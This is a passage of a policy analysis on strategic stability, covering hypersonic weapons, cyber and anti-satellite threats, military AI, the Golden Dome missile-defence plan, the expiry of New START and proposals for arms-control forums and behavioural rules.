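Regional aims could also explain much of the build-up. If Chinese leaders expect a war over Taiwan, a larger arsenal might make Washington more hesitant to intervene, even if the United States had no missile defences. The dual-capable DF-26 fits this explanation better than the silos for intercontinental missiles, which are also consistent with a response to American missile defences. The DF-26 threatens American bases in the region but cannot reach most of the United States. Low-yield warheads for regional missiles would be further evidence of regional aims, because they would give Beijing an option for limited nuclear use but would not help it overcome American missile defences.

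Status is another motive. Xi Jinping wants China to have a "first tier" military by 2050, in the 2018 American review's translation. Stefanovich thinks status explains much of the interest in hypersonic weapons, and quotes India's defence minister, who celebrated a 2024 test because it put India in a "group of select nations". A government that wants prestige may build a weapon even if no rival's programme makes it necessary.

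Official complaints don't settle which motive matters most, because every government has reason to present its weapons as a response to somebody else's. The 2018 review notes that Russia and China were developing their own missile defences while criticising America's. China's November 2025 white paper denounces Golden Dome and says that China has never taken part in a nuclear arms race, but as the Arms Control Association observes, it gives only a limited explanation of the country's large build-up. Missile defence is probably one of several causes for China. It looks like the main one for Russia's gliders, with status and the persistence of old design bureaus helping to sustain the project.

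### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the Trump administration's plan to defend the whole United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Its newest and most expensive element would be interceptors in low orbit that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. A glide vehicle is attached to its rocket at that stage, so its ability to manoeuvre later would not protect it.

Satellites in low orbit keep moving relative to the ground. An interceptor that flies at 5 km/s and has two minutes to reach a missile can travel 600 km, so it can reach missiles within an area of about 1.1 million square kilometres. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so only about one interceptor in 450 would be close enough to a given launch site at any moment. Well-chosen orbits would improve this ratio. But on these figures, the United States would have to add hundreds of interceptors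 to counter each additional missile that an opponent launched from the same place at the same time.

When Trump presented the plan in May 2025, he put its total cost at $175 billion and promised to finish it in about three years. That month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system able to stop only one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. Congress provided a first instalment of about $25 billion that summer, and the Space Force awarded the first prototype contracts for the interceptors in November 2025.

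Russia and China can't be sure that Golden Dome will fail, and they have to plan forces that will serve for decades. Both could therefore build more missiles even if their own engineers doubted that the system would work. They could also prepare to attack the interceptors, since destroying a few dozen at the right moment would open a gap in the defence. That would give them a reason to strike satellites just before a nuclear launch, so American officers who saw interceptors disappear could reasonably expect a launch to follow. China's white paper already describes the plan as a threat to security in space and promises to "resolutely counter" acts that threaten its core interests.

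The American reaction to China's silos may depend more on targeting policy than on fear. If American plans for damage limitation assign two warheads to each silo, 320 new silos would require 640 more warheads, about two-fifths of the old New START warhead limit. This would be true even if American forces were no more vulnerable than before.

The 2026 review could break this link. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the review will reportedly give less weight to damage limitation, and Colby said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". If Washington adopted that view, it would have less reason to match China's silos, and Acton's damage-limitation window would be less likely to tempt a president. But many in Congress want a larger force. They have already provided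 money to reopen missile tubes on American submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on its land-based missiles.

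## Why research is divided by technology

Golden Dome would involve all four technologies. It is meant to stop hypersonic gliders, it would need AI software to track many targets at once, and an opponent could attack its satellites with missiles or its networks with malware. Yet most research on strategic stability deals with one technology at a time. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability* (Roberts, 2021), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, provides the fullest evidence of this. It assesses what researchers had learned over the previous decade.

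### Roberts's review of the literature

Roberts found that researchers "only rarely" explore how technologies interact. This is an informed judgement, not a count. One catalogue already listed nearly 300 publications, and Roberts chose enough studies to illustrate the main patterns and disputes. The review covered English-language work available at the end of 2020, mainly from American and European universities and think tanks, and left out Russian and Chinese writing.

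The review's own examples support the finding. In the part on how "multi-domain warfare" would affect efforts to restore deterrence after fighting has begun, four of the five works quoted focus mainly on one technology (autonomous systems, drones, AI or quantum sensors). Such studies are of limited use to officials, who would face several technologies at once in a crisis.

Roberts sorted the claims by whether they concern peacetime, a crisis or war. The peacetime claims concern, for example, a state's willingness to accept limits and its ability to verify a treaty. In a crisis, new technologies might affect how well leaders can read an opponent or consult their allies. In war, they might change the value of striking first or the incentives to use nuclear weapons. Researchers have written most about war and least about peacetime, and far more about how wars escalate than about how they end.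 One of the few claims about ending a war came from a workshop participant, who pointed out that an attack on the enemy's leaders might leave nobody to negotiate with.

Nearly every claim about how these technologies affect stability has a counter-claim. Better targeting makes a first strike more tempting, but better protection for weapons makes it less so. Mixing conventional and nuclear operations raises the risk of nuclear use, but a wider choice of non-nuclear responses lowers it. New sensors help inspectors, but new technologies also make cheating easier to hide. Roberts doubts that researchers can settle these disputes soon, because they have so little real data. Both claims in some of these disputes could be true, for different countries or at different stages of a war.

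Researchers also seldom say when a technology will be mature enough to have the effect they predict. Someone who puts all their warnings together can easily assume that the technologies will all arrive at once, which Roberts considers misleading. Suppose a scenario needs four technologies, each with a 50 per cent chance of being ready by 2040. If they develop independently, the chance that all four will be ready by then is about 6 per cent. That chance would be higher if progress in AI sped up the other three, but it would still be lower than the chance of any one technology being ready.

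Later work mostly follows the same pattern. In *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, Krause, Peh and Warren cite Roberts and propose asking whether a new technology gives a state a real or perceived advantage, adds to uncertainty, or affects communication between states. But they assess hypersonic weapons, quantum technology and AI largely one by one. The 2026 collection edited by Trinkunas and Lin has separate essays on cyber operations, AI and precision weapons, although its *Introduction* describes how sensors, AI and precision weapons could together threaten mobile missiles. Wan's 2026 study of multidomain escalation is a clearer exception, so the division may have weakened somewhat since 2020.

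### A survey of 25 experts

*Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), written for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), reports a survey of 25 specialists in strategic stability, deterrence and disarmament. They came from Europe, North America, South Asia, East Asia and South Africa. They rated how much each of five technologies affects stability through eight military tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the share who answered 4 or 5.

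| Task | Hypersonic | Cyber | Directed energy | Space | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid disarming strike | 68% | 24% | 14% | 62% | 24% |
| Surprise attack | 56% | 14% | 9% | 47% | 19% |
| Disrupting targeting and analysis | 16% | 52% | 5% | 81% | 66% |
| Deceiving the enemy's sensors | 4% | 52% | 19% | 38% | 52% |
| Disrupting communications | 24% | 81% | 38% | 85% | 42% |
| Delegating launch authority | 0% | 19% | 0% | 19% | 42% |
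| Concealing forces | 4% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 28% |
| Protecting forces | 20% | 23% | 33% | 47% | 19% |

The experts gave their highest scores to space and cyber capabilities that could disrupt communications. They rated hypersonic weapons highest for a disarming strike. Ellison and colleagues attribute this to the weapons' speed, manoeuvrability and ability to evade defences, which they say leave less time for warning. But Tracy and Wright's flight calculations found that gliders save little or no time over intercontinental distances, so some experts may have been repeating a common claim. Cyber operations and AI scored low for disarming strikes, probably because they would mostly support the weapons that destroy the targets.

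Small differences in the table mean little. The percentages for hypersonic weapons are consistent with 25 answers, but the others are consistent with 21, so four experts apparently skipped those questions. The gap between 85 and 81 per cent would then come from a single person's answer. A high score also doesn't show whether the effect is good or bad. An expert who gave space capabilities a 5 for protecting forces may have thought they would make a second strike more secure.

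The survey asked about each technology separately, which is a bigger limitation for studying combined effects. Experts could express concern about gliders and about anti-satellite weapons, but had no way to say that gliders make the loss of warning satellites more dangerous.

### Possible reasons for the division

Roberts suggests that studying one technology may be "an analytic necessity or convenience". Schneider and colleagues' wargame, which took about two years and 115 teams, gives an idea of how much harder it is to study two. To also test whether a cyber exploit is more dangerous when a team has hypersonic missiles, the researchers would have had to measure the exploit's effect separately among teams with and without the missiles, then compare the results. Each measurement would rely on half the teams, and the comparison would combine the errors of both. Making it as precise as the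 original result would require about four times as many teams and, at the same pace, about eight years.

Researchers have documented the shortage of data. Krause and colleagues point out that if nobody has used a technology on a large scale, its effects are by definition still unseen. In *Strategic Stability in a Rapidly Changing World*, a 2026 interview in Texas National Security Review, Trinkunas says the effects of interactions between the new technologies are "simply unknown". Recent wars are beginning to provide some evidence, but outsiders can't tell, for example, how much cyber and space operations each contributed to the 2026 attack on Iran.

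Secrecy is another documented obstacle. According to Ellison and colleagues, a lack of information about states' cyber weapons held back the debate for years, until journalists and freedom-of-information requests revealed more from about 2018. Trinkunas and Lin's *Introduction* adds that cyber attacks become public only occasionally, probably because they had spectacular effects, so the known cases are unlikely to be typical. A plausible inference is that secrecy also keeps the fields apart, because governments usually restrict access programme by programme. Somebody who knows how a cyber weapon works may therefore know nothing about the weak points of a warning satellite.

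Differences in training probably also divide the research, though the evidence is indirect. Roberts complains that much of the literature uses highly technical or academic language that officials find hard to follow. Specialists may have the same trouble with each other's work. Few researchers are well trained in both the aerodynamics needed to calculate a glider's path and the experimental design needed to test how people react to a cyber weapon.

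Funding is the explanation with the weakest support. Research sponsors may prefer projects on a single technology because their budgets and offices are organised that way, but Roberts says nothing about this. Ellison and colleagues chose their five technologies for their relevance to nuclear operations and mention that three are also NATO priorities, a slight sign that official categories influence what researchers study. Roberts, however, looked for interactions between technologies in a review that came from a government laboratory. Researchers could test this explanation by counting the grants that cover one technology and those that cover several.

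### The same questions for every technology

Studies of single technologies would be easier to compare if researchers asked the same questions about each technology. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, Chyba (2020) proposes eleven such questions, grouped along three axes.

The first axis is how quickly a technology advances and spreads. This includes whether rivals can see the progress, because a government that can't may assume the worst. It also includes whether the technology is a weapon or an "enabling" technology with many uses, such as AI, because enabling technologies are much harder to inspect.

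The second axis, deterrence and defence, covers whether an attack could provoke a nuclear response, whether the victim could identify the attacker, whether the victim might mistake another use of the technology for preparations for a first strike, and whether the available defences would calm a crisis or make it worse.

The third axis is the effect on decisions in a crisis. A technology might give a government more reason to strike first, or leave it with less time or information. It might also increase the risk of what sociologists call "normal accidents", which happen in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and too fast for people to step in.

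Chyba examines gliders, anti-satellite weapons and AI-aided surveillance, and uses cyber operations as an example. The rough picture below combines the framework with evidence from recent wars and experiments.

| | Pace and spread | Deterrence and defence | Decisions in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic weapons | Flight tests let rivals follow progress | The attacker is easy to identify, but the warhead and target may not be | The target may stay unclear until the last few minutes |
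| Cyber operations | Cheap, and progress is mostly invisible | The attacker may be hard to identify, and spying can look like sabotage | False or missing data could mislead leaders |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Missile tests are visible, and jammers are common | A conventional attack could look like the start of a nuclear one | Leaders may lose warning when they need it most |
| Military AI | Fast, largely commercial and partly secret | Better surveillance could threaten mobile missiles | Analysis could be quicker, but people may trust it too much |

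The questions are most useful when they turn a general worry into something researchers can check. On the question of time, Chyba cites the Chinese nuclear expert Li Bin, who put the flight time of an American submarine-launched warhead at 14 minutes from 4,000 km away. The glider in Tracy and Wright's model had covered 3,100 km after ten minutes and was flying at about 6 km/s, so it would need roughly 12.5 minutes to cover 4,000 km. The difference of a minute and a half is unlikely to change Chinese policy by itself.

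The question about defences also applies to satellites. The Pentagon has considered quickly launching replacements after an attack. That could help in a long conventional war, but Chyba notes that leaders who feared an imminent nuclear attack would not be reassured by a satellite due to arrive several hours later. Spreading the warning sensors over more satellites beforehand would do more for crisis stability.

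HCSS's *Shifting sands of strategic stability* (2022) uses another framework, which follows each technology through production, proliferation, deployment and use. This framework suits negotiators who want to know at what stage they could still impose a limit. Chyba's questions are better for judging what might happen in a crisis.

Neither framework automatically reveals interactions, since a researcher can fill in every cell of the table above without comparing the rows. Chyba does consider one combination, in which satellites and AI track mobile missiles, hypersonic weapons can hit the missiles before they move, and the threatened country prepares to blind or hack the satellites. Each side then has to act at the speed of its opponent's software. Chyba calls this "a dangerous brew". The problem is real, but the essay includes no estimate of how likely any of the steps are.

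### The case for specialised studies

Applying Chyba's eleven questions to each of the four technologies requires 44 answers. Applying them to every combination as well (six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four) would require another 121, and most of the answers would be guesses.

Guesses also become less reliable when a scenario depends on several of them in sequence. If a path to nuclear war has five steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole path has a 17 per cent chance. But if the true figure for each step could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, the total could be anywhere from 3 to 59 per cent, a range too wide to be much use for policy.

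A narrow claim is much easier to prove wrong than a scenario that combines four technologies. Critics could challenge a single number in Tracy and Wright's flight model, and a few interceptions over Kyiv disproved the claim that nobody could stop hypersonic missiles. Someone defending the broader scenario can respond to evidence against any part of it by adjusting another.

Scenarios that combine technologies also tend to include threats but leave out countermeasures. Trinkunas says in the 2026 interview that the war in Ukraine made some contributors to the collection less pessimistic, because it showed that new technologies also lead to countermeasures. For example, if an army uses AI to search for mobile missiles, its opponent may have tampered with the images used to train the AI.

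These are good reasons to keep doing specialised work, but adding up the results is safe only if the technologies don't affect each other. Two correct studies, one of gliders and one of anti-satellite weapons, could still leave out a glider attack after the warning satellites are gone. The shared command failure in the hundred-launcher example is just as easy to overlook.

Researchers could find such cases without studying all eleven combinations. They could start with a system that several technologies threaten, as Acton did with nuclear command systems, and examine only the interactions that affect it. For the Baltic scenario, a useful first step would be to calculate how many minutes of warning the United States would have against a glider after losing one, two or three particular satellites. That would require public estimates of what the satellites can detect and a model of the glider's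 flight, both of which specialists have already produced.

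## Why arms control is divided by domain

Diplomats separate the four technologies even more sharply than researchers do, partly for practical reasons. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow limited objects each side could count, such as missiles, launchers and bombers. Nobody can count malware or AI models in the same way.

### How New START worked

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Every missile had an identification number, and the two governments exchanged lists of their weapons twice a year. They also promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to monitor each other.

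Inspectors could make 18 visits a year. Up to ten of these were to bases with deployed weapons, where they could pick a missile and count its warheads. Ten missiles a year sounds like very few, but it is enough to make large-scale cheating risky. Suppose a country put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. If inspectors picked ten missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be

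1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

in the first year, and about 88 per cent over two years. The method works because missiles are expensive, slow to build and much the same from one visit to the next.

New START's rules were based more on what inspectors could see than on what would matter in a war. A bomber counted as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The Avangard glider came under the treaty because Russia mounted it on an intercontinental missile, not because of its own abilities. Péczeli (2024) explains in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that the treaty did not cover weapons that follow a ballistic path for less than half of their flight. Either side could raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in the treaty's joint commission, but that did not guarantee a limit. Kinzhal, Tsirkon and Dark Eagle stayed outside the treaty, as did cyber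 operations and military AI.

### Code, models and satellites

Péczeli writes that none of the usual methods of verification work for many enabling technologies. There is nothing to count, on-site inspections don't apply, and satellites can't monitor them. A country can copy a program in minutes, whereas replacing a scrapped missile takes a long time. An inspector who approves a piece of software also learns little about what will be running the next day.

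Inspectors who read a country's code closely enough to judge it may also find flaws to exploit. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists cited in Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), consider this a general obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but that much openness may also give away military secrets.

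Governments can count satellites easily but find it hard to establish what they are for. A satellite that can repair another can also damage it, so whether it fell under a ban on "space weapons" would depend on what its owner intended. Similarly, governments could probably find the largest AI data centres from their size and power use, but they could not tell from this whether a model trained there was meant for military or commercial use.

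Perry World House thinks people often overstate these obstacles. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not be out of date within months. Commercial developers have already published some standards and testing practices that an agreement could refer to. The point about speed is reasonable for new systems but less convincing for updates to software that armed forces already use.

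### After the treaty expired

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked on a new agreement. Donald Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball.

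The two sides may also have had an informal understanding. Two days after the treaty ended, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. If the deal existed, it did not lead to negotiations. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had refused a dialogue under current conditions. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

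China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Trump said he had raised arms control in Beijing in May and called the conversation just the beginning, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. On 19 November he met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen, where the three declared that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

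When New START ended, its limits on missiles lapsed, and so did the two countries' promise not to interfere with each other's verification satellites. That promise had given both a legal reason to leave some satellites alone in peacetime.

### A forum for each subject

| Forum | Mandate | Members | Output by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN working group on an arms race in space | Recommend norms and elements of a possible treaty | All UN members | No treaty; the group's mandate runs until 2028 |
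| UN talks on cyber security | Rules for how states use computer networks | All UN members | Voluntary norms, a directory of contacts and a decision in 2025 to set up a permanent body |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Elements of an agreement on such weapons | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | A final declaration, but no clear mandate for binding negotiations |
| Military-AI summits (REAIM) | Responsible military use of AI | Governments that choose to attend, along with companies and researchers | Non-binding declarations |
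| Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference | Review how the 1968 treaty is working | 191 parties, but not India, Pakistan or Israel | No agreed outcome in May 2026 |
| UN General Assembly | Any subject, including AI in nuclear command | All UN members | Non-binding resolutions |
| P5 process | Nuclear doctrine and risks | United States, Russia, China, Britain and France | Joint statements, but no arms control |

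The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail. Perry World House notes that even cutting the draft to the treaty's most basic principles did not produce consensus.

The talks on autonomous weapons have broad support but have not produced a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records a large majority in one General Assembly vote. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few military powers can hold them up. EconoTimes, a minor news site, reported in *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* that a review conference in November 2026 left it unclear whether binding negotiations would begin.

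The countries whose nuclear command systems matter most are the hardest to bring into agreements on military AI. At a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul involving nearly 100 countries, governments adopted a text calling for human control over actions concerning nuclear weapons. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign it. Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration of the next summit, held in Spain in February 2026. In late 2025, well over a hundred states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

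Different forums would handle different parts of the Baltic scenario, in which Russia blinds American warning satellites. A laser attack would fall under the space talks, while hacking the ground station would fall under the cyber talks, even though the loss of warning is the same. Diplomats at the military-AI summits could discuss a program that misreads the remaining data. Since New START expired, no negotiated limit has applied to the gliders that make a clear radar screen weaker evidence that no attack is coming. The P5 could discuss all of this together, but they have produced little in more than 15 years.

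### Explanations for the split

Mandates keep the subjects apart in day-to-day work. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers conventional weapons, so its meetings are a poor place to discuss nuclear command. In November 2026 a UN committee passed a Russian resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. According to Kommersant, the draft left out military uses. But governments write the mandates and can change them, as they did when the present space group replaced two rival processes, one backed by Western states and the other by Russia. A narrow mandate is therefore often a sign that governments did not want a wider discussion.

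Separate ministries probably contribute to the division. Before the US–China summit of September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the work on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The summit also produced a plan for a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. If a Chinese drone guided by AI rammed an American ship, both arrangements might apply. The overlap is consistent with that explanation, but there is little direct evidence that ministries have prevented broader talks.

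Malware limits are harder to verify than missile limits, which explains why there are treaties on missiles but none on malware. But governments have also failed to limit things that are easy to see, and verification problems don't explain that. They could count long-range gliders much as they count ballistic missiles, and many countries can track the debris from a test that destroys a satellite. New START was verifiable too, but the United States still declined to keep its limits. Péczeli similarly concludes that the biggest obstacle is how much political effort governments are willing to make.

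The desire to protect an advantage fits the record best, because rival powers have sought rules for each other's weapons. Russia and China have long promoted a treaty against placing weapons in space, which would not stop anyone from developing or testing ground-launched missiles. The United States stopped its destructive anti-satellite missile tests in 2022, then backed a General Assembly resolution calling on others to do the same. The resolution passed with 155 votes, but Russia and China voted against it. Similarly, Péczeli concludes from the 1922 naval treaty, whose members had already faced limits on their warship budgets, that governments find it easiest to give up what they have already decided not to build.

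Countries with fewer weapons have their own reasons to resist limits. According to Wan, states without nuclear weapons see new technologies partly as a way to make up for their military weakness. Ukraine's use of drones shows why they might be reluctant to give up that option.

### When linking subjects blocks agreement

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, including all nine nuclear-armed states, and decides everything by consensus. It has not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban in 1996. For several years around 2000, China would not accept talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons unless the conference also negotiated on weapons in space. The United States refused to negotiate on space weapons, and neither negotiation took place.

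China dropped that condition in 2003. In 2009 the members agreed on a programme of work that covered both subjects, but Pakistan then blocked it, mainly because the proposed ban on production would have left India with its existing stocks. Linking the two subjects was therefore only part of the problem, because a rule that lets any member stop the work can also halt talks on a single subject.

Linking subjects in one negotiation makes any agreement less likely. If three subjects each have an even chance of agreement and governments negotiate them separately, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. If governments insist on settling all three together, the chance of success is 12 per cent. Russia and the United States now both attach such conditions to nuclear cuts. Putin has repeatedly demanded binding limits on missile defence first, according to Péczeli, while Trump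 wants China to take part.

But linking the subjects can also make governments more willing to agree, because it allows trades between them, and these odds don't account for that. Péczeli points out that Russia and China can expand their nuclear forces faster than the United States, which leads in making advanced computer chips. A government might accept a limit where it is ahead in return for one where it is behind. Agreements on a single subject can also push competition into other areas. After 1922 the naval powers built fewer battleships and put more effort into auxiliary ships.

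A sensible compromise would be for states to discuss the four technologies together but sign a separate agreement on each. They would learn how the technologies affect each other without letting a dispute about satellites delay a deal on missiles.

### Talks that crossed the boundaries

The United States and Russia briefly tried something close to this. In June 2021, Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to hold a "strategic stability dialogue", which had one working group on future arms control and another on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The second group's title defined its subject by the effects of a weapon, so it could have covered a conventional glider, malware or a laser. The group might have addressed all the main escalation routes by having each side explain which attacks would alarm it most. The two sides met only three times before Russia invaded Ukraine in February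 2022, and they reached no agreement.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The statement addresses a launch ordered by a machine, which neither government was known to be planning. It does not cover a program whose output misleads the people in control, and outsiders cannot verify whether either country is complying. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the statement was not a formal agreement. It still has some value, because an official who proposed an automatic launch system would now have to explain why the leader should break a public promise.

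The September 2026 summit in Washington went further in one respect, by creating a means of communication. The Chinese account says that AI "must be kept under human control" but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The American account announces a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats this as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. Lonergan argues that it isn't arms control, since it limits nothing and has no provision for verification or enforcement.

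Such a channel could help if an autonomous weapon malfunctioned and the other side mistook the malfunction for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would count as an incident. Each side could tell whether the other was complying, because it would know whether the other had answered, but there is also reason to doubt that the other would answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

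The plan for communication between the two armed forces may prove more useful, because it does not depend on first establishing that AI caused the trouble. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese account gave few details. Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that, according to Bessent, the AI dialogue had begun by 11 November.

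Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests using such talks to exchange assessments of particular weapons. One government would say what it thinks the other's new weapon can do, and the other could correct it. This might have prevented mistakes like the American decoys of the 1960s, which were designed to fool a Soviet defence that did not exist. But a government that benefits when others overestimate its weapons may prefer not to correct them.

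### Rules for behaviour

Several researchers would rather limit what states do than what they own. Wan calls this a behavioural approach and draws on work by Ulrich Kühn and Heather Williams. The approach suits technologies that nobody can count, and one rule can cover several technologies at once. The proposals below, mostly from Péczeli, include a few limits on hardware for comparison.

| Proposal | Escalation route it would narrow | How others could check |
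|---|---|---|
| Include long-range gliders in a successor to New START | Arms racing | Inspections and satellites, as for missiles |
| Exchange ten-year plans for missile defences | Arms racing caused by fear of future defences | Satellites can watch construction and launches |
| Let Russia measure the speed of American interceptors | Crisis instability caused by fear that defences would stop retaliation | Russian observers would bring their own equipment |
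| No cyber operations against nuclear command | Crisis instability and misinterpreted warning | Mostly impossible until the victim finds an intrusion |
| Keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites | Misinterpreted warning | Telescopes and radars can track an approach |
| Advance notice of missile tests and space launches | A launch mistaken for an attack | Warning satellites detect unannounced launches |

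The proposal on gliders would cover ground-launched weapons of intercontinental range, whether nuclear or conventional, so nobody would have to check which warhead a glider carried. It would exclude Dark Eagle and the DF-17 because their ranges are too short, although such weapons may be more likely to hit radars or command posts in a regional war.

The offer to let Russia measure interceptors is clever because observers could learn their speed without taking anything apart. Péczeli expects the test to show that American interceptors in Europe are too slow to catch Russian intercontinental missiles. The result might not completely reassure Moscow, because in a 2020 test over the Pacific, the newer of the two interceptor types to be measured destroyed a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile.

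**Cyber attacks on nuclear command.** Wan notes that Washington and Moscow held initial discussions in 2021 about putting nuclear command off limits to cyber operations. Péczeli proposes a political commitment to this effect, enforced by the threat of a response in kind. That threat seems the weakest part of the proposal, because carrying it out would mean a cyber attack on a nuclear command system, which the commitment is meant to prevent. The response might also hit the wrong country if the victim misidentified the intruder.

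Shared systems cause another difficulty. To make the promise clear, the United States would have to identify the satellites and networks that belong to its nuclear command, and this would amount to listing its most important targets. If it kept the list secret, an opponent could break the promise without knowing. The two governments could start with systems whose role is public, such as the main warning satellites and radars, so that an intruder into those systems could not claim ignorance.

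A promise might also make the discovery of an old intrusion more alarming. Officers who might otherwise assume that a foreign program in their network was there to collect intelligence would know that the other side had broken its word. The promise would therefore work best if both sides first removed their existing intrusions, but neither could verify that the other had done so.

Compliance with **keep-out zones** would be much easier to see. The United States, Russia and China would agree not to move their satellites within a set distance of one another's high-altitude satellites. Péczeli cites a proposal by Carnegie researchers for 700 km. A satellite closing at 100 metres per second would need almost two hours to cross that distance, so the other satellite's owner would have time to ask questions or move it.

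In the geostationary belt, a zone reaching 700 km in both directions would take up nearly two degrees of the ring. Many satellites already have neighbours closer than 700 km, so the rule would need exceptions. It also would not cover jamming, hacking or ground-based lasers, so in the Baltic scenario Russia could obey it and still blind the satellites. If a satellite did enter the zone during a crisis, Washington would have two hours to decide whether to attack it first.

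Notice of launches is the most practical of these measures, because the United States and Russia have exchanged notices of long-range ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The brief warning before the first Oreshnik strike showed that such arrangements can survive a war in which the two countries are on opposite sides. Extending them to China and to gliders would reduce the kind of confusion that followed China's 2021 orbital test. Notices would help much less in a war between the countries that exchange them.

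### Wan's recommendations

Most of these proposals still deal with one kind of weapon. Wan wants governments to "de-silo" the subject in several steps. Each nuclear-armed state would first work out, with its ministries, allies and companies, what it now means by strategic stability. Wan thinks governments too often describe escalation as unpredictable or uncontrollable, which lets them avoid examining their own plans.

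States would then map scenarios in which operations in several domains combine, and compare their results. Allies could start with wargames and joint exercises, and rivals could join when relations improve. This would most directly address the problem of misinterpreted warnings, because an opponent might learn in advance which attacks the other side could mistake for part of a nuclear attack. Nobody could verify that a government had described its fears honestly. An opponent might also use what it learned to choose targets, so governments would probably have to discuss types of system instead of particular satellites.

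Wan also suggests updating older agreements on military encounters, which looks like the best place to start. In 2021 Norway and Russia revised their agreement on incidents at sea to include remotely operated deep-sea vehicles. Rules that cross domains are not new, since a 1989 Soviet–American agreement already restricts the dangerous use of lasers and harmful interference with command networks during peacetime encounters. Compliance with such agreements is relatively easy to judge because the affected crews or troops are there to witness what happens, which would rarely be true of a cyber operation or the dazzling of a satellite.

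At the global level, Wan recommends regular meetings between the chairs of the UN processes, more contact with companies, and a system for tracking new technology. The body that oversees the chemical weapons ban has a scientific advisory board, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has nothing comparable. Regional forums could also discuss combined risks. These steps would cost little and would not require any state to give up a weapon, which makes them easier to agree on but limits what they can achieve.

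A stronger rule would protect a target from every kind of attack. The United States, Russia and China could promise not to disable one another's missile-warning satellites by any means, whether a missile, a laser, malware or another satellite. This would cover both versions of the Baltic scenario. The owner would soon know that a satellite had failed, but might not know why. The greater difficulty is that each government would have to give up an attack its planners may want. Russia would have to let NATO's missile defences keep their early warning, and the United States would have to leave Russia's satellites alone even while they tracked American missiles.
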